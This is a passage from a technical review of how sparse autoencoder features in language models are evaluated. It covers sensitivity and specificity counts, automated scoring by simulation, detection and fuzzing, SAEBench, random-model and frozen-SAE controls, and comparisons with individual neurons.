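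Forms of address may have a separate feature. Neuronpedia lists " HM" and " Majesty" as the tokens that one layer 0 feature promotes most, followed by others such as " Buckingham" and " Wembley". Layer 6 has a second feature with a royal label. It fires on 1,700 tokens in a million, and Neuronpedia lists first names such as " Philip", " William" and " Ferdinand" as the tokens it promotes, so it may respond to titles that come before a name. A phrase such as "King Philip" could activate this feature, feature 3906 or both.

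A fair test of a feature depends on the layer. Minegishi and colleagues tested SAEs on GPT-2 small with 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, half with the same meaning and half with different meanings. They checked whether the most active feature on the word was the same in both sentences. In one pair, the top feature promoted "shuttle" and "gravity" when "space" meant outer space, and a different one promoted "Layout" and "vacated" when it meant a gap. SAEs separated different meanings better from about the sixth layer on, so a feature in an early layer may fail on "Stephen King" because the model's activations don't yet separate the meanings, rather than because of a fault in the SAE.

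In the same tests, accuracy rose with dictionary size up to an expansion factor of about 64 and then levelled off. Standard ReLU SAEs balanced precision and recall better than TopK or JumpReLU SAEs, but the TopK SAEs used a k of 96 to 384, far above the usual range for this model. An acknowledged weakness of the method is that the most active feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning.

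Another check is to insert a feature's strongest tokens into unrelated text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* did this with features that seemed to track reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of them responded to the inserted tokens alone. The result would be harder to interpret for a royalty feature, because a sentence with "throne" and "monarch" inserted does, in a sense, mention royalty. Inserting "King" as a surname avoids this problem.

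Probes can show what kind of errors a feature makes, but not how common they are. For that, someone has to count on ordinary text. Suppose feature 3906 fires on 560 tokens in a million, as it does on Neuronpedia, and that people label the tokens as royal or not. Every other number in this table is invented:

| Per million tokens (invented) | Royal | Not royal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 448 | 112 | 560 |
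| Feature is silent | 352 | 999,088 | 999,440 |
| Total | 800 | 999,200 | 1,000,000 |

The specificity is 448/560 = 80%, and the sensitivity is 448/800 = 56%. The usual statistical definition of specificity would give 999,088/999,200, or 99.99%, which makes the feature look almost perfect. Overall accuracy is just as misleading, because the feature classifies 99.95% of tokens correctly, while one that never fired would still classify 99.92% correctly.

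The 112 false alarms and 352 misses still need reading. If most of the false alarms are people called King, the feature tracks the word rather than the concept. If they are scattered over unrelated text and nearly all weak, they resemble the weak activations of the Arabic feature, and a threshold would remove many of them. If most of the misses are queens, either the feature is about kings or a narrower feature has taken over the queens. If the misses are spread evenly over all royal words, the feature may fail to fire when the signal is faint.

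How often a feature fires limits how sensitive it can be. With 800 royal tokens in a million, a feature that fires 560 times can detect at most 70% of them, even if every activation is correct. The layer 4 feature for "King" fires 150 times, so it can detect at most 19%.

Specificity is much easier to measure than sensitivity. A random sample of 200 activations would estimate the 80% figure to within about six percentage points. Measuring sensitivity requires a sample of royal tokens, which occur about 800 times in a million, so a thousand random tokens would probably contain one or none. Searching for a list of words such as "king", "queen" and "throne" is faster, but it misses royal expressions that aren't on the list, and the feature may fail on exactly those.

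Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid searching for test text by having a language model write it. They give the model 15 passages that activate a feature, and it writes ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. They tested this on an SAE with a million features for Gemma-2-2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Average sensitivity was lower in SAEs with more features.

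Human raters, who didn't know where each passage came from, judged that 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate a feature were indistinguishable from its real examples. They said the same of 83% of the real examples, so the generated text was not the main problem. A larger problem was that the researchers had to exclude 79% of the features in the largest SAEs, because these features fired too rarely or didn't fire on shortened versions of their own examples.

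This method measures a feature's sensitivity to whatever its example passages have in common, rather than to a concept chosen in advance. If a feature's 15 passages all contain "King", the new passages will too. The feature could then score 100% while missing every mention of a queen, so the slower count is still needed to show that it responds to royalty in general.

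## Scoring many features: human raters, language-model raters and benchmarks

Case studies can't show what a typical feature is like, because researchers choose features that are easy to analyse. Finding out requires a sample of features chosen regardless of how easy they look to interpret, and a quick way to score each one.

### A blinded human rating

A single rater, co-author Adam Jermyn, scored features and neurons from Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model without knowing which were which. The 14-point rubric covered his confidence in an explanation, how well the activations and promoted tokens fitted it, and how specific it was.

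A unit's strongest examples often make it look more specific than it is. Suppose a neuron fires at 9 or 10 on kings and at 2 to 6 on recipes and football scores. Its 20 strongest examples would all be about kings, even if kings made up only 1% of its activations. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided the range from zero to each unit's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. Jermyn scored each sampled interval separately against the overall explanation.

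Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, or two to three for each. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't guess what the neuron represented. The researchers considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, though they called that cutoff very subjective.

The gap is too large for a slight bias to explain, but with only one rater, there is no way to tell how much another would have agreed. The sample also left out dead and extremely rare features, which made up only about 11% of this dictionary, but the same exclusion would have removed more than half of the features in Nanda's replication.

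### Language models as raters

Human rating is too slow for thousands of features. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an automated method for neurons, now known as simulation, which researchers soon applied to SAEs:

1. Run the model under study on a large amount of text and record where the feature fires.
2. Show a second language model some of these passages, with the activations, and ask it for a short explanation.
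3. Give a language model only the explanation and some new passages, and ask it to predict the feature's activation on every token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is the feature's score.

Suppose a feature fires only on "king" and its explanation is "royalty". On "The king and the doctor walked in together", the predictor marks only "king", so the correlation between its predictions and the feature's activations is 1. On "The king and the queen walked in together", it also marks "queen", and the correlation falls to about 0.65. The same feature and explanation therefore get different scores depending on whether the test text includes the word "queen".

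Cunningham and colleagues used this method on small Pythia models. They list the first five features in one dictionary, which makes a fairer sample than hand-picked examples:

| Explanation by GPT-4, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number "5", and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
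| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The highest-scoring feature sounds polysemantic. The method measures how well an explanation predicts activations, and an explanation that lists several unrelated things can still score well.

Features also tended to score less well in later layers, where they had little advantage over directions found by simpler statistical methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later features may be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the output.

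For each feature, Bricken and colleagues had Claude predict activations on 60 nine-token passages, half of them drawn from across the feature's activation range. Features again scored well above neurons. In a second test, Claude used the explanation of a feature or neuron to judge whether it would promote a given token. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

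### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced it with simpler yes-or-no questions. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the language model predicts whether the feature fires on those tokens.

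Scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 3.1 70B would have cost about $590 for detection and $680 for fuzzing at the prices used in the estimate. Simulation would have cost $3,600 or $18,700, depending on whether the researcher had access to the probabilities that the scoring model assigns to its input.

Using both tests can help identify token-in-context features. Suppose a feature fires on "king" only in chess text, but its explanation is just "the word 'king'". Fuzzing will probably give a high score, because the right token is marked in the activating passages. Detection will give a lower score if the test set includes "king" in other kinds of text, because the explanation wrongly implies that the feature fires there.

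Paulo and colleagues tested whether the scores match human judgement by having people rate 81 explanations against 700 passages. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

A low score on any of these tests may mean that the explanation describes the wrong kind of pattern. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Its detection score was only 0.6. They therefore added a test of whether an explanation predicts how the model's output changes when researchers intervene on the feature. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on this test.

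### How scores mislead

For a rare feature, a predictor that always answers zero is almost always right. This earns it high accuracy but no credit under correlation, and Bricken and colleagues assigned a score of zero when Claude made the same prediction everywhere. The interpretability test in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of benchmarks, has ten random passages and four that activate the feature. A judge that always answered "no" could therefore reach 71% accuracy (10 out of 14) without using the explanation.

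Overly broad explanations are harder to catch. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" gets a high simulation score, although the feature doesn't fire on most uses of the word. The explanation has high recall, because it covers nearly all of the feature's activations, but low precision, because most of its predictions are wrong. If "stop" is the concept, the feature has high specificity and low sensitivity. A test that mostly measures an explanation's recall therefore rewards specific features and hardly penalizes insensitive ones.

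Adding random text doesn't solve this. In the test by Bricken and colleagues, the random half was 270 tokens per feature. If 800 tokens in a million are royal, as in the invented count for feature 3906, those 270 tokens would contain 0.2 royal tokens on average. They would rarely include a word like "queen", which could show that "royalty" is too broad an explanation for a "king" feature.

The choice of examples also affects the explanation. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based only on the examples that activated a feature most strongly were concise but missed many weaker activations. Sampling from the whole range of activation strengths captured more of the weaker activations, but sometimes produced explanations too vague to be useful.

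*SAEExplainer* (2026) tests explanations by having a language model write new text from them. Neuronpedia's label for one feature was about web development instructions, but text written from that label didn't activate the feature, which responded to the programming language Dart. An automatic label for another feature was "third-person singular verbs", but that feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

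A feature's score can also change even though the feature stays the same. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) rescored features from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model, while varying one part of the procedure at a time. It measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value near 1 means that features keep their scores, and a value near 0 that the differences are mostly noise.

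| What they varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Source of the text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Language model writing the explanation | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

When features were scored by simulation or detection, the ten best in one random draw of text did not reliably overlap with the ten best in another. A new draw from the same source shouldn't change the ranking, though some of the variation between sources may be genuine, because a feature for code has little to respond to on Wikipedia. Fuzzing, which agreed best with human raters in the earlier study, was the method most sensitive to rewording the same explanation in this one.

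Averages were steadier, with the mean detection score staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text sources. Even so, the SAE's design explained very little of the variation on Pythia-160M, so a small difference between two designs could easily come from the scoring procedure. SAEs trained on language models with random weights can also get high average scores. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several random draws and treating a reliability below 0.5 as a warning. They tested only one layer of each model and always used the same language model as the judge.

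### Measuring sensitivity across whole dictionaries

Tian and colleagues, whose method generates new text resembling a feature's own examples, also compared whole SAEs and found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. On Gemma-2-2B, it was between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. They found the same trend on Pythia-160M, in dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features. The trend appeared in all seven SAE designs they tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. At a fixed dictionary size, a higher L0 generally went with higher sensitivity.

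Absorption is a more likely cause of this decline than feature splitting, because it leaves arbitrary gaps in what a feature covers. Splitting alone shouldn't cause the decline. If a "king" feature splits and one part responds only to chess, the test for that part uses passages about chess, so its narrower meaning doesn't lower its score. Another possibility is that features in large dictionaries depend on details too subtle for the language model writing the passages, or the people checking them, to detect.

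The correlation between sensitivity and automated interpretability scores was only 0.24. The interpretability scores came from SAEBench's 14-passage test, in which a score of 0.9 allows at most one mistake. None of the 14 passages is included to check whether the feature fails to activate when its concept is present. When Tian and colleagues looked at features with high sensitivity but poor interpretability scores, most seemed easy to interpret, so they attributed the low scores to noise in the automated test.

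*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that when a rare feature in a TopK SAE was active on a passage, it stayed active on a paraphrase 69% of the time. But it was also active on 45% of paraphrases of other passages, which means much of that stability was unrelated to the passage's meaning. A modified SAE raised these rates to 76% and 51%, leaving the gap between them almost unchanged.

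### SAEBench

Explanation scores start with a feature and ask what it means. Concept benchmarks start with a known concept and look for features that represent it, so they can reveal concepts that the SAE has missed or scattered. Karvonen and colleagues combined both approaches with a reconstruction measure in SAEBench:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How much of the model's prediction performance survives |
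| Automated interpretability | Whether an explanation helps a language model pick out activating passages |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features can identify a labelled concept, such as a profession or a language |
| Absorption | How much first-letter information has moved out of the main features for that letter |
| RAVEL | Whether editing features can place Paris in Japan without changing the language spoken there |
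| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of dangerous biology but keeps other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether ablating a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether ablating the features for one class leaves the classifiers for other classes intact |

They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features and L0s from 20 to 1,000. On Gemma-2-2B, the tests often disagreed about which settings were best. The table adds the sensitivity results from Tian and colleagues:

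| Measure | Larger dictionary | Higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Often worse |
| Sensitivity | Worse | Better |
| Absorption | Worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs | Better |
| Spurious correlation removal | Worse for most designs, better for Matryoshka SAEs | Often best at a moderate L0 |

A researcher who looked only at loss recovered and automated interpretability would always choose the largest dictionary. Judging by the other three measures, that dictionary's features seem more likely to miss instances of their concepts or to split a concept among themselves. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

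The ranking of designs also changed. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs recovered the most loss, while Matryoshka SAEs were fifth of seven. Yet Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests, especially at L0s between 40 and 200. Standard SAEs were worst at reconstruction, but large ones with an L0 above 200 were best at identifying a concept from a single feature. On GPT-2 small, however, Gao and colleagues had found that TopK SAEs generally beat standard ones on 61 similar tasks. Both groups describe this kind of test as noisy.

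An SAE can score higher than other SAEs on these tests and still do poorly. Simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tests, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites other studies in which SAE features did worse than methods trained on labelled examples.

### When a small model lacks the concept

On Pythia-160M, the reconstruction results followed the same pattern as on Gemma-2-2B, but the results of most tests based on labelled concepts did not. Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage in removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents spelling, professions and demographic groups too weakly for the tests to work properly, so they based their main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B. Even Gemma-2-2B contained enough knowledge for only one of the available unlearning tests.

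A low score on a small model can therefore be due to the SAE or the model. One way to tell which is to train an ordinary classifier on the model's activations, using labelled examples. Suppose the classifier identifies royal words in Pythia-70M with 95% accuracy, while the best single SAE feature reaches 65%. The activations contain the information, but the SAE has failed to put it in one feature. If the classifier reaches only 67%, the SAE's low score is little evidence of a fault in the SAE. SAEBench's absorption test includes a similar check, counting only words whose first letter a classifier can identify from the activations.

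### Words with several meanings

In the sentence-pair test by Minegishi and colleagues, an SAE gets a pair right if the shared word's top feature differs between the two sentences exactly when its meaning does. The scores can be compared with those of two useless SAEs, one that always gives a word the same top feature and one that gives it a different top feature every time.

| SAE | Same-meaning pairs correct | Different-meaning pairs correct | Accuracy | F1 |
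|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per word | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.67 |
| A new feature every time | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Ideal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Minegishi and colleagues warn against relying on different-meaning pairs alone, since random features would do extremely well on them. They recommend accuracy or F1 as safer. But F1, unlike accuracy, favors the opposite failure, because an SAE made up entirely of single-token features would score 0.67. Their ranking of designs, which puts standard SAEs ahead of JumpReLU and TopK, is based on F1, so some of the standard SAEs' lead could come from using the same feature for a word regardless of its meaning.

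A different top feature also doesn't prove that the SAE has found the word's meaning. One pair contrasts "ball" as a formal dance with "ball" in sport. The top feature for the sporting sense promotes "player" and "handler", which fits. The top feature for the dance promotes "oons", "istics" and "park", as in "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". The pair counts as a success even though the dance feature seems to track the spelling, like the "king" features that promote "pin" and "dom".

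The SAEs in these experiments were also trained by default on sentences from the same dataset as the test pairs, so the results may not hold for SAEs trained on general text.

In GPT-2 small, reconstruction error rose with depth, so choosing the layer with the lowest error would favor the early layers, where SAEs did worse on this test of separating meanings. But the evidence for the later layers comes only from different-meaning pairs, and L0 also rose with depth. With more features active on each word, the top feature may change more easily even when the meaning doesn't.

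## Comparisons with random models, random dictionaries and plain neurons

A feature that fires on every "king" and on nothing else would do well on most of the tests described so far, even if the language model had learned nothing about kings. The word "king" is in the vocabulary before training, and the model turns it into the same vector each time it occurs, so an SAE could pick out that repeated vector.

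Bricken and colleagues point out that activations reflect both the text and what the model does with it, so an interesting feature could come from either. To find out which, researchers need a control, such as the same kind of SAE trained on a model with random weights.

### Shuffled weights in the one-layer model

As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their trained one-layer transformer, then trained an SAE on the shuffled model's MLP activations. The shuffled model had the same weights in different positions, so any difference between the two models had to come from structure that the original had learned.

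Many of the resulting features fired cleanly on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Most of the others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as LaTeX or code, and the researchers couldn't find explanations for them that made much sense.

A feature counted as single-token if the most active token was the same in all 20 examples from its highest activation interval. The shuffled model had more single-token features than the trained one, and its single-token features were purer, often firing on the same token even in their weakest intervals.

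A sparse autoencoder can find a feature for "king" even in a model whose weights have been shuffled. Shuffling gives "king" an arbitrary vector, but the vector is the same every time, and the shuffled layers turn it into another arbitrary pattern that mostly repeats. A trained model varies its activations for "king" with the context, which probably makes a feature for the bare token harder to isolate. Shuffling also destroys any similarity between the vectors for "king" and "queen", so a royalty feature should survive only by luck. A royalty feature in the trained model is therefore much better evidence of learning than a "king" feature.

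The automated scores pointed the wrong way. When Claude predicted activations from explanations, the features of the shuffled model had a higher median score than those of the trained model. The reason was that the shuffled model's features fell into two clusters, one of single-token features that were trivial to explain and one of polysemantic features. With invented numbers, the effect looks like this:

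| Model (invented) | Single-token features | Other features | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 30%, each scoring 0.8 | 70%, each scoring 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| Shuffled | 60%, each scoring 0.9 | 40%, each scoring 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.9 |

In this example, the mean scores are almost equal and the shuffled model has the higher median, even though most of the trained model's features are more than token detectors. Comparing scores within each cluster avoids this confusion. In the real data, outside the single-token cluster, the trained model's features scored higher than the shuffled model's, which did about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

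Human raters scored the trained model's features higher than the shuffled model's. The shuffled model's scores again formed two clusters, one at 0 and one above it, but even the higher cluster scored below the trained features. This is partly because the rubric awards points when the tokens a feature promotes fit its explanation, and the shuffled features earned none of those points.

The trained model's features differed most clearly from the neurons and the shuffled model's features in their effects on the output. When Claude judged which tokens a feature would promote, its median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's features, 53% for neurons and 50% (chance) for the shuffled model's features. A shuffled model was bound to fail this test because its output weights connect each feature to arbitrary tokens. But the trained model could have failed too, so its 74% is evidence that it uses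 at least some of these directions in ways that match their explanations.

### Random versions of Pythia

The shuffled model had only one layer. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
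|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomized throughout | Random, matched in the same way | Random, matched in the same way |
| Step 0 | Pythia's published starting weights | Pythia's published starting weights |
| Noise control | Fresh random vector at every token | Trained |

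In the noise control, "king" has a different vector each time it occurs, so an SAE has no repeated pattern to find. If the SAE's features still scored well, the scoring method would be flawed.

The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, using 100 million tokens, an L0 of 32 and an expansion factor of 64. They scored 100 random features from each SAE by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and randomized models overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the trained and randomized models. Varying the expansion factor from 16 to 128 on Pythia-160M didn't change the conclusion, and neither did using a billion tokens in some experiments.

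Loss recovered is useless for comparisons with a random model, because such a model predicts text very badly whether or not the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations.

On Pythia-70M, features from the randomized versions scored lower than those from the trained model, but the gap closed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues see this as consistent with the 2023 control by Bricken and colleagues, in which, as they describe it, automated scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. But Bricken and colleagues report in their appendix that the shuffled model had the higher median score when the task was to predict activations. Only the test on promoted tokens and the human ratings clearly favored the trained model. The two studies also used different scoring methods, SAE designs and parts of the model. A researcher working on a small model therefore can't assume that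 automated scores will distinguish it from a random one.

Heap and colleagues expected the features themselves to differ, so they also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over tokens. If p_t is the share of the activation in a feature's strongest examples that falls on token t, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "king" has an entropy of 0. One that fires equally on "king", "queen", "throne" and "monarch" has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39.

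In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers hold more abstract features. In the randomized models it tended to be lower, and the features did not become more complex with depth. The average fuzzing scores did not show this difference. Entropy doesn't measure meaning, so it is useful only alongside evidence that a feature's tokens belong together. The noise control had consistently high entropy, and a feature that fired equally on "king", "carburettor", "Tuesday" and a comma would get the same 1.39 as the royalty feature.

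### Why random networks yield clean features

Part of the explanation is simple algebra. Suppose a vector x is a sum of a few concept directions, so that x = Dz + ε, where the columns of D are the directions, z lists the strength of each concept and is mostly zeros, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves z the same. If "king" was present in one token out of 10,000 before the multiplication, it still is afterwards. A random layer can therefore pass on sparse structure that was already in the text.

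Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, so Heap and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data. SAEs could describe sparse inputs with far fewer active features than they needed for Gaussian noise. The difference was much smaller after both had passed through a random two-layer MLP, apparently because the MLP made its outputs fairly sparse regardless of the input. Word vectors showed a similar effect. Random networks may therefore preserve sparse structure in their inputs, create more, or both. The researchers left open which matters more in transformers.

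On this account, a random model carries information about which token it received, and an SAE trained on the model finds that information, so the result isn't necessarily an error. Heap and colleagues accept this reading, and they don't claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which is easier to misread as a claim that the method is worthless.

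Language models may also be an unusually hard case for the comparison with random models. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that SAEs extracted considerably more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that rare patterns in text tend to correspond to meaningful concepts, since a rare word usually stands for a specific idea, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. SAEs would therefore find more meaningful features in a random language model than in a random chess model.

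### SAEs with frozen random parts

A different control leaves the language model alone and stops part of the SAE from learning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested three such baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** every feature keeps the random direction it started with, and the encoder learns when to fire it.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting point has to stay at 0.8 or above.
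- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, and the SAE learns only thresholds and directions.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features and 500 million training tokens. The researchers repeated them on a later layer and on Llama-3-8B. Two of the tests separated the baselines from one another:

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
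|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU, L0 of 160) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing facts with RAVEL (BatchTopK, L0 of 160 or more) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Two other tests showed less difference between frozen and fully trained SAEs. A soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 for automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. When the task was to identify a labelled concept from a single feature, the frozen-decoder and fully trained SAEs both scored 0.70 at an L0 of 225, and the frozen-encoder SAE scored 0.65. Random guessing would score 0.50.

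The paper concludes that good results on these tests aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. It presents this as a critique of evaluation methods, not a judgment of SAEs. The critique is stronger for some baselines than for others.

The soft-frozen decoder does best, but it is also the least random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still rotate by about 37°, so one that starts at a right angle to a concept can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. One could therefore fairly argue that a soft-frozen SAE has learned a great deal. But the researchers introduced the baseline because they had seen the loss level off early, while ordinary SAEs' directions were still near their random starting points. If ordinary SAEs' directions don't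 move much further, limiting the rotation isn't much of a handicap.

The frozen-decoder SAE's score for identifying concepts is unsurprising, since its encoder can still learn. One of its features could fire on exactly the right royal words while its decoder direction remains random. A test based only on when a feature fires can't detect this. Reconstruction and editing depend on the direction, and the frozen-decoder SAE was clearly worse than the trained SAE at both.

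The frozen encoder is the strictest test of whether the detectors are learned. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for automated interpretability, on a test where half the passages activated the feature and guessing would score 0.5. So most random detectors don't look meaningful, although some do. Some of the best-scoring baseline features had explanations as abstract as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

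The paper attributes scores like the frozen encoder's 0.65 on labelled concepts to the size of the dictionary. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, and the test uses only the best match.

The same effect should be stronger in a small model, because a random dictionary covers a smaller space more densely. If directions are spread evenly, the closest of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.09 with any given concept's direction. In Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 has a cosine of about 0.18, which is twice as high but still not a close match. These baselines have been run on models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect on Pythia-70M is unknown.

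### Do features still beat neurons?

Random controls show whether a feature depends on learning, but not whether finding it requires an SAE, because a trained model's own neurons are also learned and might represent the same feature.

In the 2023 blinded ratings, features had a median score of 12 out of 14 and neurons had 0. Bricken and colleagues also looked for the neuron closest to each feature they studied in detail. For the DNA feature, the closest neuron responded to DNA in only a tiny share of its examples. The closest neuron to the base64 feature, with a correlation of 0.18, fired on base64 but also on code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. The closest neuron to the Hebrew feature, with a correlation of 0.1, responded to a mixture of non-English languages and was also the closest to the Arabic feature.

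The automated comparison is less reliable. Its test passages included many examples chosen because they activated the feature or neuron being tested. When the researchers reweighted the passages to match ordinary text, many features' scores dropped close to zero, while neurons' scores changed less. If a feature fires on only one token in 100,000, even a small rate of false alarms ruins its score. Neurons were active on almost half of the tokens in random passages, so their explanations had more activity to predict correctly. The reweighted results probably reflect the difficulty of scoring rare features more than which unit is more meaningful, but the size of the features' lead did depend on how the passages were sampled.

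Several studies from late 2026 evaluate neurons much more favorably. Cammarata audited Qwen3-32B, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata attributes much apparent polysemanticity to neurons coming to detect related patterns. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

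Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one thing and on how far down the activation range one looks. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Bricken and colleagues sampled evenly across the whole range because neurons look cleaner at high activations, so differences in method may explain some of the gap between the median of 0 and the 90%.

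Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, study neurons more fully in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest. A language model given a neuron's description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage.

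This was an easy test because the comparison was with random text, which rarely includes near misses. Two other results are harder to dismiss. Where a neuron fired strongly, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. The researchers' agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

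Shone and Dunlap reach a similar conclusion by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. They find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on both computer security and the Bible, but it adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

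A comparable neuron for "king" might make that token more likely after "Stephen", in chess books and in fairy tales. Its effect would be perfectly consistent, but it would be the output version of a single-token feature, not a representation of royalty. These findings therefore don't directly contradict the 2023 ratings, which gave more weight to consistent activations (up to 5 of the 14 points) than to consistent effects (up to 3).

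### Whether the neuron results reach small models

Most of the new results come from much larger models than those studied in this literature. Qwen3-32B has about 450 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M, and the Llama model has more than 100 times as many.

The best evidence on model size comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured the share of neurons a model has to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%. The share also fell with size in all three other families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts.

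If the trend continues in smaller models, a model like Pythia-70M would need an even larger share of its neurons, and they would be less sparse than those in the recent studies. But the smallest model tested is almost four times the size of Pythia-70M, and the trend does not directly measure what the neurons mean. Small models do need fewer neurons in total, about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model compared with 286,000 in the largest. A complete description of what happens on one token would therefore be shorter.

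Cammarata's experiments with image models suggest a different prediction. When those networks had less capacity, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones. The one-layer language model gives some support to both predictions. One of its neurons responds to a mixture of non-English languages, which could count as a broad concept, but another responds to a mixture that includes academic citations and Korean text, which is much harder to describe that way.

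The 2023 ratings are still the most direct comparison on a model this small, and features scored much higher than neurons in them. Repeating the ratings with the newer methods for describing neurons would be useful and take few resources.

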